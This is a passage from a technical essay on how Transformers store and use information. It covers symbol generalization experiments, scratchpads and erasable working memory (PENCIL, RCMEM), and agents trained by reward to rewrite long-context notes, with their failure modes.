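The vocabulary flip compares two tasks that give the model different information. In the string task, the word "copy" or "reverse" specifies which rule T5 should apply, so the letters are only a second cue that agrees with the first. A classifier gets no such word. It has to rely on either an obvious cue, which half of the alphabet the letters come from, or a relation between letters that it must infer.

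The scores on the string task fit this explanation. A network that always followed the letters would score 0, because the researchers left out palindromes, whose copies and reversals are the same. One that chose between copying and reversing at random would score 0.50. T5's 0.75 and 0.72 therefore suggest that it followed the word about three-quarters of the time and the letters otherwise. Just 80 mixed examples raised both scores to at least 0.99, so T5 could probably carry out both rules all along and had only been picking the wrong one.

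The classifiers' scores are far below the 0.50 that guessing would give. To get 0.00, a network has to recognize the half of the alphabet every time and give the wrong label every time, so these networks had learned the shortcut extremely well. A network whose memory failed would be more likely to score near 0.50. The repetition task with 10% mixed examples shows the same thing in a different way. T5 was then right on 93% of the strings with a repetition in the evaluation set, which had the same mixture as the training data. That is exactly what it would get by being right on all the usual examples and on 30% of the swapped ones:

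$$0.9 \times 1.00 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.93$$

The shortcut alone would give 90%, so there was little left to gain by learning the real rule.

The zero-shot results are the strongest evidence against the memory explanation. When the letters were not a misleading cue, T5 scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on every classification task, and it detected repetitions about as well as it reversed strings. It did all this in one output step, so one step was enough for these tasks at these lengths, although T5 may have relied on similar vectors instead of a general rule.

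One step is also enough in principle, because a Transformer can compare all the letters at once instead of looping. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a Transformer's layers can do. Zhou's RASP-L builds on it. One RASP operation lets every position count the positions that hold the same letter. For "hello", the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and a string contains a repetition if any count is above 1. Another program reverses a string by having each position read the letter at the matching position from the other end. Comparing the result with the original detects palindromes. Weiss and colleagues also trained a two-layer Transformer on a harder counting task, guiding its attention as well as its answers, and it reached 99.9% accuracy.

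Zhou and colleagues attribute the Transformer's lack of loops to its fixed number of layers. This limitation matters for a long calculation but hardly for checking ten letters. Wu and colleagues also trained a Transformer that follows a chain of assignments before it outputs a single digit, which shows that a Transformer can learn to store addressable values internally.

In *Can Transformers learn symbolic rules?*, a poster about the T5 study, Gröndahl and Guo (2022) suggest that repetition detection was hardest because no simple heuristic solves it and the two matching letters can be anywhere. In the other classification tasks, the network has to compare only particular pairs of positions. This plausibly explains why the shortcut was so hard to get rid of, but the explanation doesn't depend on T5 lacking memory. Letting T5 write its comparisons in a scratchpad before giving the label would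 have tested the proposal more directly.

### Models that know a feature and ignore it

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used much the same design with sentences instead of letters. It tested RoBERTa, a Transformer that classifies text without writing any. In one task, the main verb of every positive training example ended in "-ing", and "the" came before "a", so a model could learn either pattern. Each test example fit only one of the patterns, which showed which one the model had learned.

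The team trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch on between one million and one billion words, and also tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Control experiments showed that most of the models could learn to classify sentences by the grammatical features when there was no other cue. But in the ambiguous tasks, the 12 models mostly relied on the surface pattern. Only the public version often relied on the grammatical feature without help.

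Warstadt's team then added a few examples that contradicted the surface pattern, as Buder-Gröndahl's group did with its mixed examples. The models trained on a billion words began to favour grammar when these examples made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data, while those trained on 10 or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%. The public model sometimes needed only 10 such examples in 10,000.

T5's jump on palindromes, from 0.09 to 0.90 as the share of mixed examples rose from 1% to 10%, looks like the same kind of threshold. Warstadt's results show that, with enough pretraining, a one-step classifier can reject a surface cue that fits its training data perfectly. When the cue was whether a sentence contained "the", which is close to T5's alphabet cue, the public RoBERTa usually classified by grammar even without training examples that contradicted the cue. The obstacle in these tasks is which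 rule a network tends to learn, and more pretraining can change that.

### Where the ability to write a symbol comes from

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suspect that T5 had already learned to reproduce tokens in pretraining. Google pretrained it by removing short stretches of text (15% of the words in the standard version) and training the network to restore them. A missing name often occurs elsewhere in the same passage, so copying it would be a good way to fill the gap. The letters k to t were new to the copying task, but T5 had already been trained on ordinary text containing them.

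Transformers without any pretraining show how much this matters. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied tasks that follow a template, such as a program that sets one variable to 1 and another to −1 and then prints one of them. The training programs and the test programs use different variable names. If the answer is a number, the group proved that a very wide one-layer Transformer will generalize to the new names, given enough varied training data. The error is at most

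$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, apart from a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Here *n* is the number of training examples, *C* is a constant, and *ρ* measures diversity, being large when no symbol appears in a large share of the examples. The proof covers a network in which only the last layer learns. The same group proved that plain networks without attention fail at these tasks however much data they get, which supports Marcus's old criticism of such networks.

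The result reverses when the answer is itself a new symbol, and large Transformers then fail even to copy a single unseen token from input to output. T5 showed the opposite pattern, as it could still copy after the flip but could no longer classify. Pretraining had given T5 a way to write the test letters, which a Transformer trained from scratch lacks.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, worked out why. In many models, each token has one vector that represents it in the input and also determines its score as a possible output. During training, a network learns never to produce the tokens that are missing from its data. Once it gives them almost no probability, nothing keeps their vectors apart, while weight decay, a common training technique that pulls all weights towards zero, also shrinks the distance between them. For two unseen tokens *i* and *j*, each step of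 gradient descent leaves a distance of at most

$$\lVert W_j - W_i \rVert_{\text{new}} \le (1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p)\, \lVert W_j - W_i \rVert_{\text{old}}$$

where *λ* is the strength of the weight decay, *η* is the step size, *r* limits the size of the network's final vector, and *p* is the highest probability that the network gives to either token. When *p* is close to 0, the distance shrinks at every step. If *λη* is 0.0001, for example, 50,000 steps reduce it to less than 1% of what it was. The network then has almost the same vector for every unseen symbol and can hardly tell them apart.

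Lazić and colleagues tested this on logic problems such as "if A then B; A; is B true?", in which a 10-layer Transformer writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the problems contained symbols it had never seen, the standard network left them out of its reasoning or replaced them with familiar ones. Adding a "copy attention" component, which passes the vectors of input tokens straight to the output, and training on 9,600 different symbols let the network handle one unseen symbol but not a problem made entirely of them. Even the standard network generalized when all the token vectors were kept fixed at their random starting values.

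The effect also occurs in Google's Gemma 3 language models, which have 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between unused tokens was 0.78, compared with 0.09 between ordinary ones. In the largest it was 0.24, compared with 0.01. When the team trained the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, and about 500 with letters or adjectives.

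This weakens the comparison between producing a token and writing to memory. A computer can write any symbol in its alphabet to any address, even if it has never done so before, but a Transformer can write only the tokens it has learned to produce, unless its designers build in a shortcut from input to output, such as copy attention. The difference hardly matters for ordinary letters and words, because the model learns to produce them during pretraining.

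Pretraining probably helped T5's classifiers too. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, analysed classification with unseen symbols, where the network never has to produce a new symbol. If training examples happen to share letters, the network may learn something about a letter that it should have learned about a pattern. If each example consists of two different letters from an alphabet of 10, two examples share a letter 38% of the time. With 1,000 letters, they do so 0.4% of the time. Which kinds of example overlap also matters, so a network can generalize better from one training set than from another that is equally diverse.

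In the zero-shot tests, T5 trained on only ten letters, with up to ten of them in a string, so its training examples must have overlapped constantly. Boix-Adserà's guarantee is very weak when examples overlap this much. T5 still did well on new letters, which suggests that pretraining had already given it either a way to compare tokens or very similar vectors for all the letters.

### Reading by position or by content

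Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues did not examine T5's internal workings, so their account of how it copies remains a proposal. As they warn, success at copying doesn't show that a network reads by position, because there is another way to copy. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) investigated how larger language models copy, using versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 70 billion weights.

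Elhage and colleagues had earlier described "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. Zhou's models probably copied strings this way. When a model reversing "d b a c" has just written b, an "anti-induction head" finds b in the input and copies the token before it, d. This is content-based addressing, with the last token written as the cue.

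Veitsman's team removed each kind of head in turn. Without induction heads, the models could no longer copy strings properly, but reversing hardly suffered. Removing anti-induction heads impaired reversing and hardly affected copying. In models trained further on one of the two tasks, removing the matching heads cut accuracy to zero. These interventions are much better evidence of how the models do the tasks than accuracy alone, at least for strings without repeated tokens.

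A search by content is ambiguous when a token occurs twice with different successors, as in Zhou's copying task. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 copied strings of up to 50 letters and digits almost perfectly, whether or not characters repeated. But when they copied meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens, nearly every error began at a token that had more than one possible successor. They made no errors on passages from recent scientific papers, perhaps because the meaning helped them choose the right successor.

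The models were also better at copying than at reversing, probably because ordinary text gives a network more practice in predicting what follows than what came before. In a more practical test, a model had to list software changes from a log either in the given order or backwards. The Llama models listed them almost perfectly in the given order but were less accurate backwards. T5 was also slightly better at copying, scoring 1.00 on copying new letters and 0.97 on reversing them.

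Further training removed this difference, but repeated tokens still caused errors. The team trained a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. It copied and reversed the strings perfectly when every token was different, but less accurately when tokens could repeat. Delétang's Transformers, which could reread their own output, also stayed close to chance at reversing strings longer than those in training. Being able to reread text does not by itself give a network a reliable way to find its place in it.

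This difficulty did not arise for T5, because its training and test strings had the same range of lengths. T5 copied short strings from a ten-letter alphabet without error, even though they probably contained many repetitions, so it may well have read by position, as Buder-Gröndahl's group proposed. It could also have matched two or three letters at a time, which would remove most of the ambiguity in such short strings. Researchers could distinguish the two methods by swapping the position information of two letters inside the encoder while leaving the letters themselves unchanged. A network that reads by position should then write those two letters in the wrong order.

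## Written working and explicit read and write commands

If text can serve as a Transformer's memory, as Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues proposed, researchers can also teach a model what to write there and when to read it back. Since 2021, researchers have done this by training models on worked examples. The early models could only add to their text. Later ones could also erase parts of it, and some can now send values to a separate store managed by ordinary code.

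### Writing the state out again

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, introduced the scratchpad. They trained language models to write out the steps of a calculation before the answer. For 29 + 57, a training example contained these lines:

```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

The number after "C:" is the carry. By the second line the model has added 9 and 7, written the 6, carried the 1 and dropped the two digits it has used. Each line holds everything the next step needs. The model can only add to its text, so it writes the new carry on a new line instead of changing the 0 on the first line to 1.

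Nye and colleagues trained models with 2 million to 1 billion weights on numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten. Without a scratchpad, even the largest models failed completely on the longer numbers, but with one, accuracy rose steadily with model size. To check whether the benefit came from the extra information a scratchpad provides during training, the team took models that had learned to use one and trained them further to answer directly. These models did not do significantly better than models that had never had a scratchpad, so the benefit seems to come mostly from writing things down during the calculation.

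Written symbols are also exact, unlike the blurred contents of a Neural Turing Machine's memory. A model that writes digits must output a single digit at each position, which rounds away small errors, but any error that remains is a whole wrong digit.

The same team had a model trace Python programs. After each line that the program runs, the model writes down the value of every variable. For the four-line program from the beginning, a trace would look roughly like this:

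```
line: x = 3
state: {"x": 3}
line: y = x
state: {"x": 3, "y": 3}
line: x = 7
state: {"x": 7, "y": 3}
```

To print y, the model needs only the latest state. Sun's later traces recorded only the variable that had changed, which made them shorter but meant the model had to search for the latest values of the others.

Tracing needed many demonstrations. A model with 137 billion weights that learned from only 374 short Python problems solved 5.1% of the test problems by tracing, compared with 10.3% by answering directly. The team then added traces of 17,000 programs that the model itself had generated, about 670,000 traces of programs that people had submitted to coding contests and similar exercises, and nine million single lines of code. With this added training material, the model solved 26.6% by tracing. These scores are from 2021 and are a poor guide to how current models perform.

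Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, turned the rewriting into a general method. A Turing machine changes one cell of its tape at a time, so the tape after each step is almost the same as before. A Turing Program is a scratchpad in which the model copies out the whole tape at every step with the small change included. For 586 + 47, it would look like this:

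```
586+47
58g+4h (1,3)
5i+e (1,33)
f+^ (0,633)
633
```

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the place where the machine is working, so "g" is a 6 and "h" is a 7. The brackets hold the carry and the result so far, and "^" means that a number has no digits left.

The team trained Transformers with 150 million weights from scratch. In the addition experiment, six of the sixteen attention heads in each layer could attend only to the nearest few tokens. The others could attend to any earlier token but received no information about that token's position. In an earlier experiment, this arrangement had helped Transformers copy long strings.

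| Task | Longest problems in training | Test problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplying by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a linear formula by gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

An answer to the first three tasks counted as correct only if every digit was right, while the last task allowed a small rounding error. Most of the tests by Zhou and colleagues went ten symbols beyond the training lengths, and these go much further. Accuracy still varied a good deal between training runs, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks it drops soon after inputs exceed the training length.

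During testing, the network could attend only to the latest 500 tokens. A full copy of two 100-digit numbers takes about 200 characters, so the latest copy always fitted, and the model did not need the older ones that dropped out of reach. It did not have to choose between an old carry and a new one from far back in the text, the kind of choice the flip-flop networks got wrong.

But copying everything makes the working very long. By my count, adding two 100-digit numbers in this format takes almost 16,000 characters, and doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples that. The model must also copy without mistakes. Hou's group proved that a Transformer can carry out Turing Programs by finding the last few symbols it wrote in the previous copy and writing the symbol that followed them there. The proof requires that no sequence of that length occurs twice on the tape. Veitsman's team found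 the same difficulty with repeated tokens in language models.

To see whether the method works for any algorithm, the group generated ten random Turing machines and trained a network on each. The networks predicted the next tape almost perfectly for tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But they predicted only one step, and a computation usually takes many. If a network got 99.9% of steps right, it would complete 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

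Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, found that a model does not need to copy the whole tape. In their format, the model begins each step by writing out the values it needs and only then gives the result, which separates finding a value from calculating with it. They trained a seven-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on traces from Python programs for 18 tasks, using only short problems, and tested it on longer ones. In one task, leaving out the repeated values cut accuracy on the longest problems from 62% to 31%. In another, which involved comparing numbers, leaving them out changed accuracy by only two percentage points, probably because the values needed were already close by.

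*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can record each write operation by adding just one pair to its text, an address and its new value. For the four-line program, the text would be "x: 3, y: 3, x: 7". To read an address, the model looks for the latest pair that contains it. In a computation of a million steps, an address has about 20 binary digits, and an instruction takes on the order of 400 tokens, or 20 if the program never multiplies or divides. A Turing Program would have to write out the whole tape for each instruction.

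In theory, this makes append-only text almost as good as a computer's memory. The construction relies on attention that always picks the latest match, and the proof does not involve training. Liu's flip-flop experiments suggest that trained Transformers have difficulty picking the latest match reliably.

### Erasing finished working

Even an economical record keeps growing, and most of what it holds is soon useless. Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, gave a model a way to delete its own working. They added three special tokens to its vocabulary, here written as **call**, **separator** and **return**, and a rule that ordinary code applies to the text:

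$$C\;\;\textbf{call}\;\;T\;\;\textbf{separator}\;\;A\;\;\textbf{return}\quad\Rightarrow\quad C\;\;A$$

*C* is the text so far, *T* is the working and *A* is the result. As soon as the model writes **return**, the code deletes the working and the three markers. Suppose the problem is (2 + 3) × (4 + 5):

| The model writes | What remains |
|---|---|
| **call** 2 and 3 make 5 **separator** 5 **return** | (2 + 3) × (4 + 5): 5 |
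| **call** 4 and 5 make 9 **separator** 9 **return** | (2 + 3) × (4 + 5): 5, 9 |
| 45 | (2 + 3) × (4 + 5): 5, 9, 45 |

One call can contain another, and the rule always removes the innermost one first, so the text behaves like a stack. The model can discard what it has just finished, but it cannot go back and change a value in *C*.

The result *A* can begin with a new **call**. The rule then replaces the old working with a new version, which comes close to overwriting. The team used this for Einstein's puzzle, a logic puzzle in which clues such as "the green house is immediately to the right of the one who keeps birds" determine who owns the fish. As the model rules out possibilities, it replaces its description of the houses with a shorter one.

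The other two tasks were about logical formulas. In SAT, the model has to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. QBF is a harder version in which the formula may have to hold for every value of some variables. In both, the model tries one value, works out the consequences, and then tries the other value if necessary. A program that carries out this search generated the training examples, including the markers. The table compares Yang and colleagues' method with a scratchpad that never erases anything. Each length is the largest number of tokens the model has to hold at once.

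| Task | Length without erasing | Length with erasing | Accuracy without erasing | Accuracy with erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 | 50% | 100% |
| QBF, 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 | 73% | 100% |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses | 151,192 | 3,335 | 25% | 97% |

These were small networks, with about 11 million weights for the formulas and 25 million for the puzzle. All of them had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the team cut off any longer text, so the low scores without erasing mostly reflect a lack of room. Both methods got 99% on a puzzle with only three houses. In a separate experiment with smaller QBF problems and an unlimited window, the method with erasing reached its best performance after less computation, because each new token had less text to attend to.

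Yang's team also proved that a Transformer with this rule can carry out any computation in a text about as long as the memory the computation needs. Without erasing, the text has to be about as long as the number of steps. The model in the proof works until its text is more than twice as long as a summary of the current state, and then replaces the text with that summary. If the summary takes 100 tokens, the model does at least 100 tokens of new work before writing the next one, so the summaries at most double the total it writes.

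The obvious cost is that the model may later need something it has erased. It then has to work it out again.

### Commands for a separate store

Fibonacci numbers show how quickly repeated work adds up. Each is the sum of the two before it, so from the starting values F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1 the sequence continues 1, 2, 3, 5. A program that finds F(5) by asking for F(4) and F(3), and finds those the same way, evaluates F(3) twice, F(2) three times, F(1) five times and F(0) three times. With one evaluation each for F(5) and F(4), that makes 15. A program that stores every result evaluates each number once and looks up the rest:

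| Number | Calculation | Taken from the store |
|---|---|---|
| F(1), F(0) | starting values | nothing |
| F(2) | 1 + 0 = 1 | nothing |
| F(3) | 1 + 1 = 2 | F(1) |
| F(4) | 2 + 1 = 3 | F(2) |
| F(5) | 3 + 2 = 5 | F(3) |

This takes six evaluations and three reads. For F(20), the difference is 21,891 evaluations against 21 evaluations and 18 reads.

Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, mention Fibonacci numbers as an example of the problem. Their system, RCMEM, which they described in October 2026, keeps PENCIL's erasing rule and adds a table outside the text. Four more special tokens mark the beginning and end of a read and of a write. To store a value *v* at address *i* of the table *m*, the model writes

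$$\textbf{write}\;\; m[i] = v\;\; \textbf{end write}$$

and ordinary code puts the value in the table. To get it back, the model makes a request inside a call, and the code supplies the value:

$$\textbf{call}\;\;\textbf{read}\;\; m[i]\;\;\textbf{end read}\;\;\textbf{separator}\;\; v\;\;\textbf{return}\quad\Rightarrow\quad v$$

The erasing rule then removes the request and leaves only *v*. Write commands also disappear from the text with the working around them, but the value stays in the table. The addressing is location-based and exact, without the blurring of a Neural Turing Machine, because the code doesn't have to be trainable by gradient descent.

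Sung and colleagues mainly tested this on the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag with a weight limit can hold. Let *P*(*n*, *w*) be the best value from the first *n* items with a limit of *w*. Item *n*, with weight *a* and value *b*, either stays out or goes in:

$$P(n, w) = \max\big(P(n-1, w),\; P(n-1, w-a) + b\big)$$

If the item weighs more than *w*, it has to be left out. The pair (*n*, *w*) serves as the address, so the model writes commands such as "P(3, 7) = 12". Different choices of earlier items often lead to the same pair. Ten items allow 1,024 selections but at most 300 pairs, because the weight limit was never above 30.

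The team trained networks of three sizes from scratch on problems with 4 to 10 items. This table gives their accuracy with a window of 512 tokens, and the average time per problem:

| Weights in the network | 4 items, PENCIL | 4 items, RCMEM | 10 items, PENCIL | 10 items, RCMEM | Seconds for 10 items, PENCIL | Seconds for 10 items, RCMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 89% | 86% | 28% | 38% | 7.9 | 6.5 |
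| 3.17 million | 98% | 99% | 74% | 92% | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| 25.2 million | 96% | 98% | 74% | 97% | 24.6 | 10.2 |

For small problems, the commands only make the text longer. From about seven items, the PENCIL texts are longer because they repeat so much work, and the gap grows quickly. The team also fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on the same examples. It learned more slowly than the small networks at first but overtook them with more training.

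A shorter text is easier to get right, so the gain might have come from the length alone. To test this, Sung and colleagues trained 3.17-million-weight networks on the RCMEM examples with the table disconnected, so the networks had to guess each value instead of reading it. With four items, disconnecting the table made no real difference. With ten, accuracy was 64% without the table and 92% with it. This intervention on the store is good evidence that both the table's values and the shorter texts contributed to the answers.

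Finding the longest common subsequence was an easier task. Given two strings of the letters A, C, G and T, the network must find the length of the longest string that can be formed from both by leaving letters out. The address is a pair of positions, one in each string. Even the smallest network eventually got everything right with either method. But the RCMEM texts were at least ten times shorter. With RCMEM the network also needed at most 25,000 examples, while with PENCIL it needed more as the strings got longer.

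The third task was to find the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of four to six points. The usual method keeps a table of the best distances so far and works through it systematically, replacing a distance whenever a detour through another point is shorter. It never solves the same subproblem twice, so storing results saves no computation. With the store, each update needs two extra reads and a write. This doubled the number of tokens, and the time per problem roughly tripled. The 3.17-million-weight model was consistently less accurate with the store than without it. The 25.2-million-weight model did better with it on four points and about the same on six.

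The store helps least on this task, even though it is the only one of the three that requires overwriting. In the other two, each address gets one value and keeps it. The examples for this task list only the updates that shorten a distance, so the network has to find the next useful update before it reads anything, and the store helps only with the addition.

### When a read goes wrong

A network can ask for an entry that doesn't exist. Sung and colleagues tried several ways of dealing with this, using the smallest network on the knapsack problem:

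| Treatment of invalid commands | 4 items | 5 items | 6 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store at all | 82% | 74% | 58% |
| Store without any checks | 74% | 55% | 28% |
| Code removes invalid reads | 86% | 73% | 68% |
| The same, and the network cannot use the store again until the next erasure | 82% | 76% | 70% |
| The same, and code also handles invalid writes | 83% | 70% | 55% |

Without checks, the network performed much worse with the store than without it, because a wrong value from one bad read spreads through the rest of the calculation. When the code removes an invalid read, the network computes the answer itself.

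Such mistakes are hard to avoid in this design. The program that generated the training examples checked the table before every step and inserted a read only if the entry was there. The network has no such check, and because its write commands disappear from the text almost at once, it usually has no record of what it has stored. It would have to replay the whole search to be sure. Sung and colleagues list this as a limitation, saying that a model can hardly learn when to use the store just by predicting tokens. The code could simply check the table every time, but then the network would no longer control when reads happen.

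*MemLLM* (2024) describes an earlier language model that learned to store facts from documents and fetch them again with written commands. Its training examples also had the commands in the right places, with each read just before the name it would help to predict. But the model had filled the store in those examples itself, with some facts missing and others wrong, so it trained on the kind of errors it would meet later. RCMEM's examples came from a program that made no mistakes, which probably made RCMEM's bad reads more damaging.

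### Does a demonstrated procedure count as learned?

RCMEM's designers built the memory and its operations, and a program demonstrated the procedure one token at a time, including what to write, where and when. Graves and colleagues also gave their Neural Turing Machine a memory and operations, but trained it only on inputs and correct outputs, so it had to learn for itself how to use them. The RCMEM networks learned to carry out a given method on new problems. They had to produce the right address, compare two options and add correctly, but did not have to discover that storing results is useful.

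People also learn long addition from demonstrations, and we accept that they have learned it. The test of learning is whether the learner can continue correctly beyond the demonstrations. A correct answer is weak evidence of that, as an experiment by some of PENCIL's designers shows. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) trained three small networks to work out whether a player can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board, using the same demonstrations of an exhaustive search for all three. One network kept its whole transcript, one used PENCIL's erasing rule, and one solved each subproblem in a fresh text that contained only the question.

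| Network | Right winner | Right winner from a valid search | Exact copy of the search | Exact copy, longer searches than in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 96.9% | 81.6% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| PENCIL | 96.5% | 90.6% | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Fresh text for each subproblem | 99.2% | 96.9% | 91.8% | 38.5% |

The network with the whole transcript identified the right winner almost every time, but about one time in six its search contained an illegal move or a wrong conclusion. On longer searches it hardly ever reproduced the demonstrated steps. With only two possible answers, a faulty search can easily reach the right one.

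A later theoretical paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the whole transcript is a problem. A demonstration contains many clues besides the intended rule. For instance, the answer to an inner step stays visible and may happen to equal the final answer throughout the training data, so the network can learn to copy it. If training favours the simplest rule that fits, the network will learn such a shortcut whenever it is simpler than the real rule. The paper proves that a network can then be perfect on complete transcripts like those in training and still fail when given one of the subproblems on its own. Giving each subproblem a fresh text removes such clues, but the designers again supply this protection.

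Turing Programs do fairly well by this standard, since their networks kept working on numbers twice as long as any in the demonstrations. So does Hua's model on many of its tasks. But training it on one task hardly helped it on others that use the same kind of algorithm, which suggests that it learned particular procedures rather than a general skill of keeping track of values. The program-tracing model of 2021 may have come closer to such a skill, despite its low scores, because each program was different and the model had to update whatever variables it contained. RCMEM's results show that a network can follow a demonstrated way of using a store, but Sung's group reports no tests of whether it can do so on problems larger than those in training.

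None of these experiments can show whether a model would start using a store without being shown how. In 2021, Nye and colleagues saw learning to do this as the next step for the scratchpad, and suggested rewarding a model for correct answers and letting it work out what to write.

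## Agents trained by reward to keep notes

Researchers have since taken up Nye and colleagues' suggestion. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, so nobody has to write a demonstration. *Uni-Mem* (2026) names about ten systems that use this method to teach agents (language models that work through a task in many steps) to manage some kind of notes. MemAgent and the Unified Memory Agent are worth examining closely because both have been tested with the training or the notes removed.

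### Rewriting one page of notes

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights to answer questions about texts far longer than they could read at once. Ordinary code runs this loop:

1. Give the model the question, its notes (up to 1,024 tokens) and the next 5,000 tokens of the text.
2. Ask the model for updated notes, which replace the old ones.
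3. Discard the chunk of text and return to step 1.
4. When the text runs out, give the model only the question and the notes, and ask for the answer.

A typical question asks where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. One article in the text names the director, and another gives the director's home. To keep a fact from an early chunk, the model has to copy it into every later version of the notes.

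The reward *R* is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model attempts each question 16 times, and training compares each attempt with the average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each successful one gets 0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. That score applies to every token the model wrote in the attempt, including its notes. A useful note is therefore penalized when the attempt fails for some other reason, and it becomes clear which notes help only over many attempts.

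The training texts had at most 60,000 tokens, which required about 12 rewrites of the notes. The longest test texts had 3.5 million tokens and required about 700 rewrites. Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, later ran the same loop on the 14-billion-weight model without training it, with room for 4,096 tokens of notes. The table gives that model's percentage of right answers on the same kind of test.

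| Method | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, no notes | 75.0 | 44.5 | 2.3 | not tested |
| Whole text, version built for a million tokens | 60.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Notes without training (Li and colleagues) | 62.2 | 42.2 | 21.6 | not tested |
| Notes with training | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |

The ordinary model accepted at most 120,000 tokens, so it did not receive most of the longer texts. The million-token version received them but got nothing right at 896,000 tokens. The untrained loop did better than either at that length, but most of the improvement came from training by reward.

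Yu's group also placed one of the two facts at the very start of the text and the other at the very end. The trained models did about as well as they did when the facts were in random places, so they had learned to retain a fact through a long stretch of irrelevant text.

The trained model did only slightly better than plain search at 896,000 tokens. When a search program picked the eight articles most similar to each question and gave them to the untrained 14-billion-weight model, that model got 74.2% of the 128 questions right, two fewer than the trained model. At 3.5 million tokens the gap was wider, with 64.8% for search and 71.1% for the trained model. The questions depend on a couple of passages that a search can find, so they aren't a very demanding test of memory.

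### How the notes lose facts

Li and colleagues divided the untrained loop's failures into those where the answer never got into the notes and those where it got in but later disappeared. The share of answers that got into the notes at some point hardly changed with the length of the text. But at 896,000 tokens, fewer than 30% of those answers were still there at the end.

A small risk of losing a fact at each rewrite is enough to cause this. If the risk is 1%, then at 896,000 tokens a fact from the first chunk has a 17% chance of surviving the roughly 179 rewrites. Over 700 rewrites, its chance is below 0.1%. For nine in ten such facts to survive 700 rewrites, the risk to each fact must be no more than about 1 in 6,600 per rewrite. This is much like the problem of gain in Gallistel and King's loops of neurons.

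Li's team reduced the risk by dividing the notes into four blocks of 1,024 tokens and rewriting only the block that had gone longest without a change. This rule kept 74% of the captured answers at 896,000 tokens and raised accuracy from 21.6% to 49.7% without any training. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 45.3%, when the model chose which block to rewrite.

Trained models still lose facts. In one of Yu's examples, the model had to find the headquarters of the company that had employed the singer Sachin Warrier. It didn't yet know which company that was, so it filled its notes with the headquarters of many. In chunk 289 it found that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai and added this to the end of its full notes, where the length limit cut it off. When it later tidied the notes, it attached the Indian city of Faridabad, left over from another company, to Tata. The model learned that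 Warrier had worked for Tata only in chunk 433, when its notes already had Faridabad in place of Mumbai.

Another failure comes from discarding the text. In one example, the model had to name the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode. It read the article about the actor, which names his brother, before the article that lists the actor as the guest star. It left the brother out of its notes as irrelevant and could not go back to the first article.

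Agents that only add to their notes don't have to copy the old ones. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks on websites, such as collecting facts from several pages. Some agents rewrote their notes at each step, while others could only add an entry. With the same kind of reward, the rewriting agents dropped facts they needed and error messages they had received, so they repeated their mistakes. The agents that could only add entries succeeded 4.1 percentage points more often. The rewriting agents caught up only after training on a much more expensive set of worked examples.

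An agent that rewrites its notes can in principle keep everything an adding agent keeps, by copying its old notes in full each time. Savadikar and colleagues therefore attribute the adding agent's advantage to rewriting being harder to learn, not to a difference in capacity. Transformers had a similar advantage over the Neural Turing Machine. An adding agent's notes keep growing, but they stayed within practical limits on these tasks.

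### Notes with titles that can change

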